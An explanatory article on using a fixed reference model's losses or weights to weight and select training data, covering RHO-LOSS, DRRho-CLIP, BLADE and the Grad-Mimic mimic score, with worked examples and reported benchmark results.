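# Using a stronger reference model's weights and update directions to guide training and data selection

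## Gradients, weights and reference models

Reference-guided training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a trained model, the reference model, is used to guide the training of another model, the learner. The reference model stays fixed throughout. Most of these methods use it to evaluate training data. Large datasets contain wrong labels and captions unrelated to their images, and a model that has already learned the task can be used to find them.

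Some methods use the reference model's outputs, some use its errors, and a recent one, Grad-Mimic, uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Evaluating Sample Utility for Efficient Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights* (Huang, Bilkhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method. It scores each training example by how far the example would push the learner's weights toward the reference's (the "mimic score"), and lets high-scoring examples count for more.

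### Loss, gradient and step

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and computes an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. A loss function measures the gap between that output and the right answer (the label) as a single number. Training changes the weights to reduce this number, called the loss.

A model's weights can be treated as coordinates in weight space, where each point is one complete setting of the weights. A model with two weights is a point on a plane, and a model with a billion weights is a point in a space of a billion dimensions. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) draws the loss as a surface above a plane of two weights, and training moves downhill on that surface. For a single example, the sample gradient is the direction in which that example's loss rises fastest from the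 current point, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient's length measures how steep the rise is.

For example, suppose a model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights at 1, and a training example has input (2, 1) and label 5. The model outputs 3, so the squared-error loss is $(3-5)^2 = 4$, and the gradient is $2(3-5)\times(2, 1) = (-8, -4)$. A training step multiplies the gradient by a small number, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weights are (1.4, 1.2), the new output is 4, and the loss drops from 4 to 1.

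In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples and averages their gradients, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. The ordinary update, which Huang and colleagues take as their starting point, moves the learner from its current weights $w$ to

$$w - \frac{\eta}{b}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_b)$$

Here $g_1$ to $g_b$ are the sample gradients of the $b$ examples in the batch, and $\eta$ stands for the learning rate.

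The plain average treats all examples alike, so bad data gets the same weight as good data. Suppose the batch has a second example with input (1, 2), whose label should be 4 but was mistakenly recorded as 0. The model outputs 3, the loss is 9 and the gradient is (6, 12). Averaging this with the first gradient gives (−1, 4), and the step takes the weights to (1.05, 0.8). The wrong label has more than cancelled the first example's effect, so the output on the first example is now 2.9, slightly further from 5 than before the step.

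None of this would be practical for large networks without backpropagation, a method for computing gradients. According to *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), it made the amount of computation in a training step proportional to the amount needed to compute the prediction.

### Layers, pretraining and fine-tuning

Networks consist of layers applied one after another, which *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) writes as the composition $f_N \circ \dots \circ f_2 \circ f_1$. The first layer works on the raw input, and each later layer works on the previous layer's output. The last layer, $f_N$, turns the features the earlier layers extracted into the final output. It usually holds a small part of the network's weights, so comparing two models at that layer takes much less compute than comparing them at every layer. Grad-Mimic mostly compares models at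 the last layer alone, on the grounds that it tends to hold the more informative features.

Developers commonly train models in two stages. Pretraining is the long first run on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning continues from the resulting weights, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while "linear probing" adjusts only the last layer. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start from the same point in weight space, but separately pretrained models normally start from different random points, which complicates any method that draws a line between their weights.

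A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, and a formula called softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give it as

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. With two classes that score 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first class a probability of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5 it gets 0.88, and at 5 it gets 0.55. So a low temperature exaggerates the difference between scores and a high one flattens it. The formula works on any list of scores, and Grad-Mimic applies it to the examples in a batch to decide how much each should count.

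### Filtering and re-weighting

Once every example has a score, a developer can use the scores before or during training. A filter keeps or drops examples before the run begins. In the two-example batch above, a filter that dropped the mislabelled example would leave the first one to move the weights to (1.4, 1.2), as it did alone. Re-weighting keeps both examples in the batch but gives them unequal influence on the update. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of a half each, the step leads to (1.33, 1.12), which keeps most of the progress, though the mislabelled example still reduces it slightly.

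Later runs can reuse a filter, and the examples it drops need no further computation. But its decisions are final, and Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Steering* that an example worth discarding late in training may have been useful early on. Re-weighting can follow such changes because it uses the learner's current state, but it requires computing scores throughout the run. Grad-Mimic re-weights examples during a first run, then combines the scores from that run into a filter for the next one.

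### CLIP and captions from the web

Much of the evidence on reference-guided training comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together, one that turns images into lists of numbers and one that does the same for text. Each training step compares every image with every caption in a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs. The loss is low when the lists are similar for the $N$ true pairs and dissimilar for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so the model was trained to match each image to its own caption over 32,767 others.

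A trained CLIP model can sort pictures into classes without labelled examples of those classes, which is called "zero-shot" classification. The user writes each class name as a caption and picks the caption closest to the picture. CLIP matched ResNet-50, an earlier image classifier, on the standard ImageNet test this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

Its training data was 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Such captions are taken from the web pages themselves, and many are poor. Radford and colleagues describe an older collection of 100 million photographs in which many "titles" were file names generated by the camera. When they kept only photographs with a title or description in natural English, 15 million remained. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also lists boilerplate text, spam and duplicates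 as faults.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for measuring how much data selection helps. It provides 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from a public archive of web pages, and fixes both the training code and the total number of examples the learner sees, so that only the choice of data varies. With a pool of 128 million pairs, training on everything gave an average score of 0.258 across 38 tests. Keeping the best 30% or so raised the average to 0.328, even though the learner then saw the same pairs several times. Random subsets gave worse results the smaller they were, so the gain came from which pairs were kept. The same selection rule helped at all four pool sizes, though least at the largest, where the average rose from 0.621 to 0.650.

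Gadre and colleagues ranked image-caption pairs by the similarity that OpenAI's CLIP computed between the image and the caption, so they were already using a trained model to select data for the next one.

*Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Pareek, Oh and Du, 2025) explains why filtering with a trained model helps in a simplified linear version of CLIP training. A fraction $\eta$ of the $n$ pairs match, and the others have unrelated captions. Without a filter, the error scales as $1/(\eta\sqrt{n})$, so if the share of matching pairs halves, training needs four times as many pairs to reach the same error. With a trained model as the filter, and provided $\eta$ is not too small, the error is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$, and twice as many pairs are enough. The mismatched pairs then raise the error roughly as much as if they were missing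 from the dataset. The result assumes that mismatches occur at random, which is plausible for careless captions but less so for spam.

### Public weights, private data

OpenAI released CLIP's weights but never the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it, and such partial releases are now common. Huang and colleagues call this "access asymmetry" and give it as a main reason for their method, because outsiders can often download a model's weights even when they cannot get the carefully chosen data it was trained on.

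Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. These figures reflect which models people download, not which models developers release. They are consistent with *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored AI developers on disclosure. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release model weights, at 32 and 26.

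The supply of possible reference models keeps growing. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion cumulative downloads of the leading open-weight language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier.

### What a reference model can supply

Suppose the learner again has weights (1, 1), and somebody has published a reference model of the same form with weights (2, 1). The reference model correctly outputs 5 on the first example and 4 on the second. The learner's developer could use this model in three ways.

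The oldest way to use a reference model is to train the learner to copy its outputs. This is called distillation, and the reference model is called the teacher. On the second example, the learner would train toward the teacher's 4 and ignore the mistaken 0. When the teacher is a classifier, the learner can train on its full set of probabilities, which carry more information than a label because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities, softened with a temperature of 20.

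Another variant of the experiment removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after correction of a single bias term that had made it predict "3" too rarely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

For language models, the learner can match the teacher's probabilities for each next word or word-piece, or train on text that the teacher wrote. Training on the teacher's text works even when its probabilities are unavailable. However, a better teacher does not always produce a better learner. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes experiments in which the learner's size and the amount of training text were fixed. Improving the teacher helped at first, but further improvement made the learner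 worse.

Another option is to compare the two models' losses. On the first example, the learner's loss is 4 and the reference's is 0, so the learner still has something to learn. On the second, the learner's loss is 9 and the reference's is 16. When the better model does worse on an example, the label may be wrong. The excess loss is the learner's loss minus the reference's, and methods based on it favour examples where it is high. These methods have to run the reference model on each example at least once.

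The remaining option is to use the weights directly. Subtracting the learner's weights, (1, 1), from the reference's, (2, 1), gives the target direction, (1, 0), without running the reference model. Training on the first example moves the learner along (8, 4), which has a large component in the target direction. Training on the second moves it along (−6, −12), away from the reference.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's requires both models to have the same arrangement of weights, at least in the layer under comparison, so "stronger" here means better trained, not larger. The method also relies on the straight line from the learner's weights to the reference's being a good direction for training. Huang and colleagues assume that the reference has a lower loss than the learner, but this does not guarantee that the loss falls along that line.

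In the weight-based methods, as in the loss-based ones, the labels come from the data, and the reference model changes only how much each example counts. The mislabelled example may count for very little, but any effect it has still pushes the learner toward the answer 0. Only distillation would have replaced that label with a 4, but when the teacher is wrong about an example, distillation also trains the learner to repeat the mistake.

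## Weighting data by a reference model's loss: RHO-LOSS and DRRho-CLIP

Methods based on the excess loss need only a reference model that can process the same examples, so the reference and the learner can differ in size and architecture. The idea dates back to at least 2010, when Moore and Lewis selected text by comparing a language model for one subject with a general one, as *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) describes. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) introduced RHO-LOSS, short for "reducible holdout loss selection", which is the version that most later work builds on.

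### Why subtract the reference's loss

Suppose a classifier's loss on a photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. Here are three invented photographs:

| Photograph | Learner's probability for the label | Reference's probability for the label | Learner's loss | Reference's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat labelled "truck" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 3.00 | 3.22 | −0.22 |
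| An ordinary dog | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| A truck seen from above | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.08 |

Ranking by the learner's loss alone would put the mislabelled cat first, and ranking by the lowest reference loss would put the dog first, although the learner has almost nothing left to learn from it. Excess loss puts the truck first by a wide margin. Neither model can predict the cat's wrong label, so their large losses on it roughly cancel.

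Mindermann and colleagues derived the subtraction from a more direct goal. They wanted to find the example that would most reduce the learner's loss on a holdout set (data kept out of training) if the learner trained on it. Trying every candidate would cost far too much, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. The amount by which a new example improves predictions of the holdout labels equals the amount by which the holdout data improve the prediction of that example's label. The second amount is

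$$L[y \mid x;\, D_t] - L[y \mid x;\, D_{ho}, D_t]$$

where $L$ is the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$, $D_t$ is the data the learner has trained on so far, and $D_{ho}$ is the holdout set. The first term is the learner's current loss. The second calls for a model trained on both sets and updated after every step, so Mindermann and colleagues replaced it with a fixed model trained on the holdout set alone. That model is the reference.

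The shortcuts change how examples are ranked. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Mindermann and colleagues compared the rankings with those from the closest feasible version of the exact rule, which retrained five networks to convergence after every step. The rank correlation was 0.76 with a single network and ordinary training steps. Keeping the reference model fixed lowered it to 0.63, and using a reference model a quarter of the size lowered it to 0.51.

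The reference model runs once over the whole training set, and the developer stores its loss on each example. At each step, the learner computes its own losses on a large random batch, subtracts the stored losses, and trains only on the tenth of the batch with the largest differences.

The main test used Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs from the web, many with wrong labels. The reference was a small network trained on a tenth of the data, and it reached 62% accuracy. The learner still reached 72%, compared with 70% using ordinary random batches. It matched the best result of 50 ordinary passes through the data in 2 passes. Across five architectures, training took on average 18 times fewer steps.

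Computation fell by a smaller factor, 2.7, because scoring examples also takes computation. *No Train No Gain* (2023) separates three sources of added computation: training the reference, running it once over the dataset, and running the learner on the examples it then skips. Many runs can share the first two, and Mindermann and colleagues used one reference for 40 runs of each of five architectures, but every run has to repeat the third.

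Neither loss worked well alone. On Clothing-1M, choosing the examples with the highest learner loss gave 65% accuracy, and choosing those with the lowest reference loss gave 48%. When Mindermann and colleagues corrupted a tenth of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, final accuracy was 28% with selection by the learner's loss, 85% with random batches and 91% with RHO-LOSS.

A weak reference is enough because it only has to fail on the examples that any good model would fail on. But the reference also has a high loss on classes that are rare in its own data, and RHO-LOSS chose fewer examples from those classes. This helps average accuracy if the classes are also rare at test time, but Mindermann and colleagues warn that it could hurt performance on minority groups, and they suggest training the reference on unbiased data.

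### Tokens and batches

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, applied the excess loss to individual tokens, the words and word-pieces a language model predicts one at a time. When they continued training a small model on mathematical web pages in the ordinary way, the loss fell notably on only 26% of tokens and was already low on another 51%. They then trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of curated mathematics, and trained the learner only on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss, keeping the rest in the text as context.

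A 1.1-billion-parameter learner averaged 38.1% on nine mathematics tests with token selection, compared with 21.6% when trained on every token. A 7-billion-parameter learner averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. The baselines never had the curated mathematics in any form, so some of the gain may come from that extra data rather than from the selection rule. The gain was much smaller in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (2026), which fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. The Rho-1 rule averaged 29.8% there, compared with 28.3% for random tokens and 28.7% for all tokens.

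*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) introduced JEST, a method that selects whole batches rather than single examples. Since a pair's loss in CLIP training depends on the rest of its batch, JEST fills a batch in 16 chunks and scores the candidates for each chunk against the pairs already chosen. When JEST discarded 90% of candidates, the learner needed 0.67 billion training examples to match an ordinary run of 3 billion. The reference model, trained on 100 million carefully filtered pairs, guided the learner's selection from a loosely filtered set of about a billion.

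### DRRho risk: the worst-case weighted loss

These methods share a rule of thumb, which is to rank or sample the examples in a batch by excess loss. It had little theory behind it. Wei and colleagues supplied some with "DRRho risk minimization", presented at the ICML conference in 2025. It builds on distributionally robust optimization (DRO), in which the learner minimizes its average loss under the least favourable weighting of the data. DRRho does the same with the excess loss:

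$$F(\theta) = \max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\big(\ell(\theta, z_i) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}, z_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(p, 1/n) \le \rho/n$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the training examples, $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the weights of the learner and the reference, and $\ell$ is the loss. The $p_i$ are the examples' shares, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. $D$ measures how far the shares are from equal, and $\rho$ sets the limit on $D$. If $\rho$ is 0, every share is $1/n$ and the reference only subtracts a constant, so this is ordinary training on the average loss. As $\rho$ grows, the maximum gives larger shares to the examples where the learner's loss most exceeds the reference's.

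The theoretical result concerns $R(\theta)$, the expected loss on new data. Let $\theta_*$ be the best model in the learner's family. With DRO and no reference, the trained model $\hat\theta$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$R(\hat\theta) \le R(\theta_*) + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\ell(\theta_*, \cdot)\big)} + \frac{C}{n}$$

For the model $\tilde\theta$ trained with DRRho, Wei and colleagues prove

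$$R(\tilde\theta) \le R(\theta_*) + \sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\ell(\theta_*, \cdot) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}, \cdot)\big)} + \frac{2C}{n}$$

The important change is that the variance of the excess loss replaces the variance of the loss inside the square root. (The factor of 2 before the first square root probably belongs in the second bound too, since the proof applies the same theorem, but the argument does not depend on it.)

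A good reference makes this variance small because any two good models have high losses on much the same examples. Suppose the best model's losses on four examples are 0.2, 0.4, 1.0 and 2.4, which have a variance of 0.74. If the reference's losses are 0.4, 0.5, 1.3 and 2.6, the differences are −0.2, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.2, with a variance of only 0.005. The reference is worse on all four examples, but a constant gap adds nothing to the variance. A weaker reference can therefore work well if its losses are high on the same examples as the best model's, which is consistent with the success of RHO-LOSS with a 62% reference.

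Wei and colleagues trained one CLIP model with a reference model and one without, then measured the variance on 200,000 training pairs. With the reference, the variance was 38% lower for images and 42% lower for captions, which shrinks the square-root term by only about a quarter.

The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. The constant $C$ grows with $\rho$, and the proof requires $\rho$ to be at least nine times a quantity that grows with the "VC dimension", a measure of how flexible a family of models is. With 192 million examples, the size of the largest dataset in the paper's main comparison, the term $2C/n$ alone exceeds the range of the loss unless the VC dimension is below roughly 30,000. Networks with tens of millions of weights are almost certainly far above that. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a benefit, but it can't be used to predict its size.

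### Matching a reference with fewer examples

A corollary compares the learner with the reference directly. It assumes that the reference belongs to the same family of models as the learner. The general form of the bound holds for any model in the family, so one can put the reference in the place of $\theta_*$. Its loss minus itself is 0 on every example, the variance disappears, and what remains is

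$$R(\tilde\theta) \le R(\theta_{\text{ref}}) + \frac{2C}{n}$$

Ordinary training on $m$ examples brings a model's loss within order $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the best possible loss. The extra term $2C/n$ shrinks to the same order once $n$ is of order $\sqrt{m}$, which is 20,000 for a reference model trained on 400 million examples.

That number should not be taken literally, because it leaves out enormous constants and assumes that the reference's training data, the learner's training data and the test data all come from the same distribution. Also, if the reference belongs to the learner's family, a developer could match it with no examples at all by copying its weights. The corollary is more useful as reassurance that a model trained from scratch with DRRho, given enough data, will not perform much worse than its reference.

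### From worst case to softmax

The shares depend on the choice of $D$. One choice gives equal shares to the $k$ examples with the highest excess loss and nothing to the rest. This is the RHO-LOSS rule applied to the whole dataset instead of one batch at a time. If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, the shares are a softmax of the excess losses. Each $p_i$ is proportional to $\exp\big((\ell(\theta, z_i) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}, z_i))/\tau\big)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature.

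At a temperature of 1, the mislabelled cat from the table above gets a share of 0.08, the dog 0.10 and the truck 0.81. At a temperature of 10, the shares are nearly equal, at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.38. The developer can fix the temperature or let training adjust it, and this choice matters a great deal when the reference model is poor.

### DRRho-CLIP

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on CLIP, where the weights work somewhat differently. For each image and each false caption, the loss is the false caption's similarity to the image minus the true caption's. DRRho-CLIP subtracts the reference model's loss from this, then weights the false captions by a softmax of the results. It does the same for each caption and its false images. A false caption gets the most weight when the learner scores it close to or above the true caption and the reference scores it well below. If a caption labeled false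 actually describes the image well, the reference will also give it a high similarity, and the subtraction will reduce its weight.

The weights for each image still sum to 1, however, so an image whose own caption is wrong keeps its full share of the update. Unlike RHO-LOSS, which suppresses bad labels, DRRho-CLIP therefore does not suppress bad pairs. Most of the experiments used DFN, a set of image-caption pairs from the web that another group had already filtered.

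In the main experiment the learner was a ViT-B/16, a mid-sized image network with a text network beside it. It trained from scratch on 192 million DFN pairs and saw 1.28 billion samples in all. The reference was OpenAI's CLIP with a ViT-B/32, which cuts images into coarser patches. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Model | Training data | Reference model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
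| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 (the reference) | 400 million private pairs | None | 63.32% |
| OpenCLIP, published run | 192 million DFN pairs | None | 67.8% |
| OpenCLIP, rerun by Wei and colleagues | 192 million DFN pairs | None | 66.94% |
| FastCLIP | 192 million DFN pairs | None | 67.37% |
| DRRho-CLIP | 192 million DFN pairs | OpenAI CLIP | 68.84% |

The learner beat its reference by 5.5 points, but the two also differed in architecture and data, and OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP training, beat the same reference by 4.5 points without using it. OpenCLIP and the learner trained on the same data, so the gap of about 1 point between them is a much better estimate of the reference's contribution, although the published OpenCLIP run used larger batches (8,192 pairs against 5,120). FastCLIP is a better control still because DRRho-CLIP is built on its code, and DRRho-CLIP beat it by 1.5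 points. Averaged over DataComp's 38 tests, the gain over FastCLIP is only half a point (55.20 against 54.69).

The reference helped far more when data were scarce. On a 12-million-pair subset of DFN, DRRho-CLIP reached 49.95% on ImageNet, compared with 43.49% for FastCLIP. DRRho-CLIP with half of the pairs did about as well as FastCLIP with all of them, and the same was true on another dataset, CC12M. These comparisons don't count the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's reference model. In a different run, Wei and colleagues used only the 12 million pairs. They trained their own reference on 9 million of them, and a learner that used this reference with three quarters of the data still beat FastCLIP with all of the data. Training the reference took extra computation.

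A poor reference can lower the learner's accuracy. With a fixed temperature and a reference that scored 36.27%, the learner reached 37.65%, compared with 43.49% without a reference. When the temperature was adjusted during training, the same reference raised the learner's score to 46.31%. Using a much better reference made little difference on 192 million pairs, where references scoring 63%, 76% and 81% produced learners scoring 68.84%, 69.19% and 68.69%. On 12 million pairs, the best reference produced the worst of the three learners. The bound suggests that this may be because a much stronger model has high losses on different examples than the learner does, but Wei and colleagues did not measure the variance for those references.

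The DRRho-CLIP paper also reports a rerun of JEST, which reached 56.40% on 192 million pairs, 11 points below FastCLIP. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Evans and colleagues, but they used batches of 32,768 and selected from loosely filtered data, where there was more to gain from selection. The rerun used batches of 5,120 and data that were already clean.

### Scaling and distillation

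Wei and colleagues tested whether the advantage lasts in larger runs by fitting the formula $E = \alpha C^{\beta}$, where $E$ is the ImageNet error rate and $C$ is the computation used for training. They trained learners of three sizes, with between 0.32 and 2.56 billion samples seen, and chose the dataset size that gave the lowest error. The fitted $\beta$ was lower for DRRho-CLIP than for OpenCLIP, so its error fell faster as computation grew. The fit covers only an eightfold range of samples seen. $C$ also leaves out the computation needed to train the reference, which matters to developers who can't download one. Wei and colleagues put that computation at about 6,400 GPU hours for OpenAI's model, compared with 376 for their learner.

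Since DRRho-CLIP changes the weights and distillation changes the targets, a learner can use both. These are the ImageNet results with OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and with a stronger ViT-B/16 that scores 76.23%:

| Training pairs | Reference | DRRho alone | FastCLIP with distillation | DRRho with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | ViT-B/32 | 49.95% | 53.21% | 53.33% |
| 12 million | ViT-B/16 | 47.57% | 50.38% | 52.58% |
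| 192 million | ViT-B/16 | 69.19% | 69.15% | 69.50% |

Combining distillation with DRRho gave the best result each time, though sometimes by very little. On the small dataset, distillation alone beat DRRho alone by about 3 points, and on the large one they were level. That would make sense if copying outputs helps most when the learner has few examples. *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024) reports larger runs that are consistent with this. Its method, ACID, uses a reference only to select data, and it stayed clearly ahead of distillation as training grew from 3 billion to 13 billion samples.

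### References that go stale

A fixed reference takes little compute to use. *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) drops the learner's loss and uses only the reference's. The frozen reference scores every stretch of data once, and the developer keeps the stretches whose losses fall in the middle range for their source. Learners of any size can reuse the scores.

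But the reference stays fixed while the learner improves. *BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found that excess losses in its own version of Rho-1 collapsed toward zero and below after about 1,000 steps. By then the learner had caught up with the reference on most tokens, and excess loss no longer distinguished useful tokens from useless ones.

BLADE uses a reference model that also reflects what the learner has trained on so far, which partly restores the term that Mindermann and colleagues had dropped in their approximation. Every 1,000 steps, it copies the learner's current weights into the reference and trains the copy briefly on curated data together with some of the selected training data. On the nine mathematics tests, BLADE averaged 29.7% with a 1.1-billion-parameter learner, compared with 25.7% for Rho-1 and 16.7% for training on every token. Its lead over Rho-1 was smaller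 for larger learners, at 43.8% against 41.1% with 7 billion parameters and 54.4% against 52.5% with 13 billion. Training the 1.1-billion-parameter learner took 494 minutes with BLADE, 432 with Rho-1 and 315 when training on every token.

Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between the learner and the reference model in weight space. Under Rho-1, this distance grew throughout training, even though both models had started from the same base model. BLADE's regular copying kept it small.

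## The mimic score: scoring data by the direction to a reference model's weights

Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the learner and the reference model as a diagnostic. Grad-Mimic scores data using the direction from the learner's weights to the reference model's. Huang and colleagues first posted the method in January 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026.

### Computing the scores and shares

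At training step $t$ the learner has weights $\theta_t$, and the reference model has fixed weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. Grad-Mimic computes the target direction, $v_t = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_t$, afresh at every step, because the learner has moved. It then takes the gradient $g_{i,t}$ of each example $i$ in the batch and computes the mimic score:

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{\langle -g_{i,t},\, v_t\rangle}{\lVert v_t\rVert}$$

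The numerator is an inner product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds the results. Dividing it by the length of $v_t$ gives the signed length of the negative gradient's projection onto the target direction. The score is positive if training on the example would move the learner toward the reference, and negative if it would move the learner away.

Suppose the learner is at (0, 0) and the reference is at (3, 4). The target direction is (3, 4), with a length of 5, and the batch has three examples:

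| Example | Negative gradient | Inner product with (3, 4) | Mimic score | Share at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| B | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −5 | −1.0 | 0.01 |

The shares in the last column come from a softmax over the batch of $b$ examples, so each share $p_{i,t}$ is proportional to $\exp(m_{i,t}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. The share then multiplies its example's gradient in the update:

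$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(p_{1,t}\,g_{1,t} + \dots + p_{b,t}\,g_{b,t}\big)$$

(The January 2025 version has minus signs in the exponents, which would give the largest share to the example that points furthest away. The later algorithm listing and the convergence proof have the signs as above.)

With a learning rate of 1, ordinary training would move the learner to (0.33, 0), because A and C cancel and only a third of B is left. Grad-Mimic moves it to about (0.71, 0.54). The ordinary step is 53 degrees off the target direction, and the re-weighted step is 16 degrees off.

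The re-weighted step is also longer, at 0.89 instead of 0.33, because A and C no longer cancel. Along the target direction, the ordinary step covers 0.20 and the re-weighted step covers 0.85. If the ordinary step were stretched to a length of 0.89, it would cover 0.53, so about half of the improvement comes from length alone, and a higher learning rate could have supplied that half. In their tests on images, Huang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of its recent gradients, so longer gradients don't automatically produce longer steps.

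The reference only affects how much each gradient in a batch contributes to the learner's update. The target direction is never added to the learner's weights, so if none of the batch's gradients would move the learner toward the reference, the update can't either.

### A linear estimate of the excess loss

Huang and colleagues contrast their method with RHO-LOSS, which compares the two models' losses instead of their weights. The two scores are more closely related than this suggests. A gradient predicts how an example's loss changes over a small move, and extending the prediction all the way to the reference gives

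$$\ell(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \approx \ell(\theta_t) + \langle g_{i,t}, v_t\rangle, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \langle -g_{i,t}, v_t\rangle \approx \ell(\theta_t) - \ell(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the excess loss, so the mimic score is roughly the excess loss divided by the distance between the models. Since this distance is the same for every example at a given step, the two methods should rank a batch in nearly the same order when the models are close together.

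When the learner and reference are further apart, the curvature of the loss between them makes the estimate less accurate. In the two-weight example from the first section, the learner was at (1, 1), the reference was at (2, 1), and the excess losses were 4 for the good example and −7 for the mislabelled one. The mimic scores are 8 and −6, which have the right signs and order but the wrong sizes.

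### Gradient length and temperature

The score divides by the length of the target direction but not by the length of the gradient. An example with negative gradient (2, 0) would score 1.2, higher than A, even though that gradient points 53 degrees away from the target direction and A's points exactly along it.

Keeping the gradient's length in the score is useful because examples the learner has already mastered have gradients close to zero, and so get scores close to zero. Cosine similarity divides by both lengths and measures only the angle, so it could still rate such examples highly. But wrong labels tend to produce large losses and long gradients, so a mislabelled example that happens to point slightly toward the reference can get a high score when the length is kept.

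*GradAlign* (2026) compares cosine similarity with the inner product in a different setting. It selects training problems for the reinforcement learning of language models by how well their gradients align with the gradient from a validation set. When some of the rewards were corrupted, cosine similarity separated clean problems from corrupted ones better than the inner product did, and it produced a better model. This may not carry over to Grad-Mimic, where the target comes from weights, but cosine similarity would be easy to try there.

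Because the score keeps each gradient's length, the effect of the temperature also depends on the scale of the gradients. If the three gradients above were a tenth as long, the shares at a temperature of 0.5 would be 0.39, 0.36 and 0.26, close to the equal shares of ordinary training. So if the gradients shrink as the learner fits the data, the re-weighting at a fixed temperature weakens during a run. The right temperature also differs between tasks. Huang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 1.0 for image classifiers and from 0.03 to 0.5 for CLIP.

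*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) notes that adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so only differences within a batch matter. Scores of 0, −0.4 and −2 give the same shares as 1, 0.6 and −1, even though no example in the first batch leads toward the reference. Grad-Mimic cannot skip a bad batch, so it still takes a step and gives the largest share to the least bad example.

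Each example's gradient is the dataset's average gradient plus a remainder, and the average part can be large. *LESSER* (2026), a study of data selection for language models, found a median cosine similarity of 0.81 between the gradients of two random batches of 128 examples. In Grad-Mimic, the average part adds the same amount to every score, so the softmax removes it and only the remainder affects the shares.

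### Scoring one layer and training them all

The score's formula works with any or all of the weights. In practice, Huang and colleagues compute the score on one layer, usually the last, and apply the resulting shares to every layer the learner is training.

The main reason is the memory and computation required. An ordinary training step needs only the batch's average gradient, but the scores depend on each example's own gradient. A ViT-B/16 image network has about 86 million weights, so storing separate gradients for a batch of 32 would take 2.75 billion numbers. For CLIP, Huang and colleagues compare a single 3,072-by-768 matrix, with about 2.4 million weights, near the end of the image or text network. Subtracting one such matrix from another takes almost no time compared with the rest of a training step.

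Each example's share is a single number, so the training code can multiply the example's loss by it before backpropagation. This scales the example's gradient in every layer of the network.

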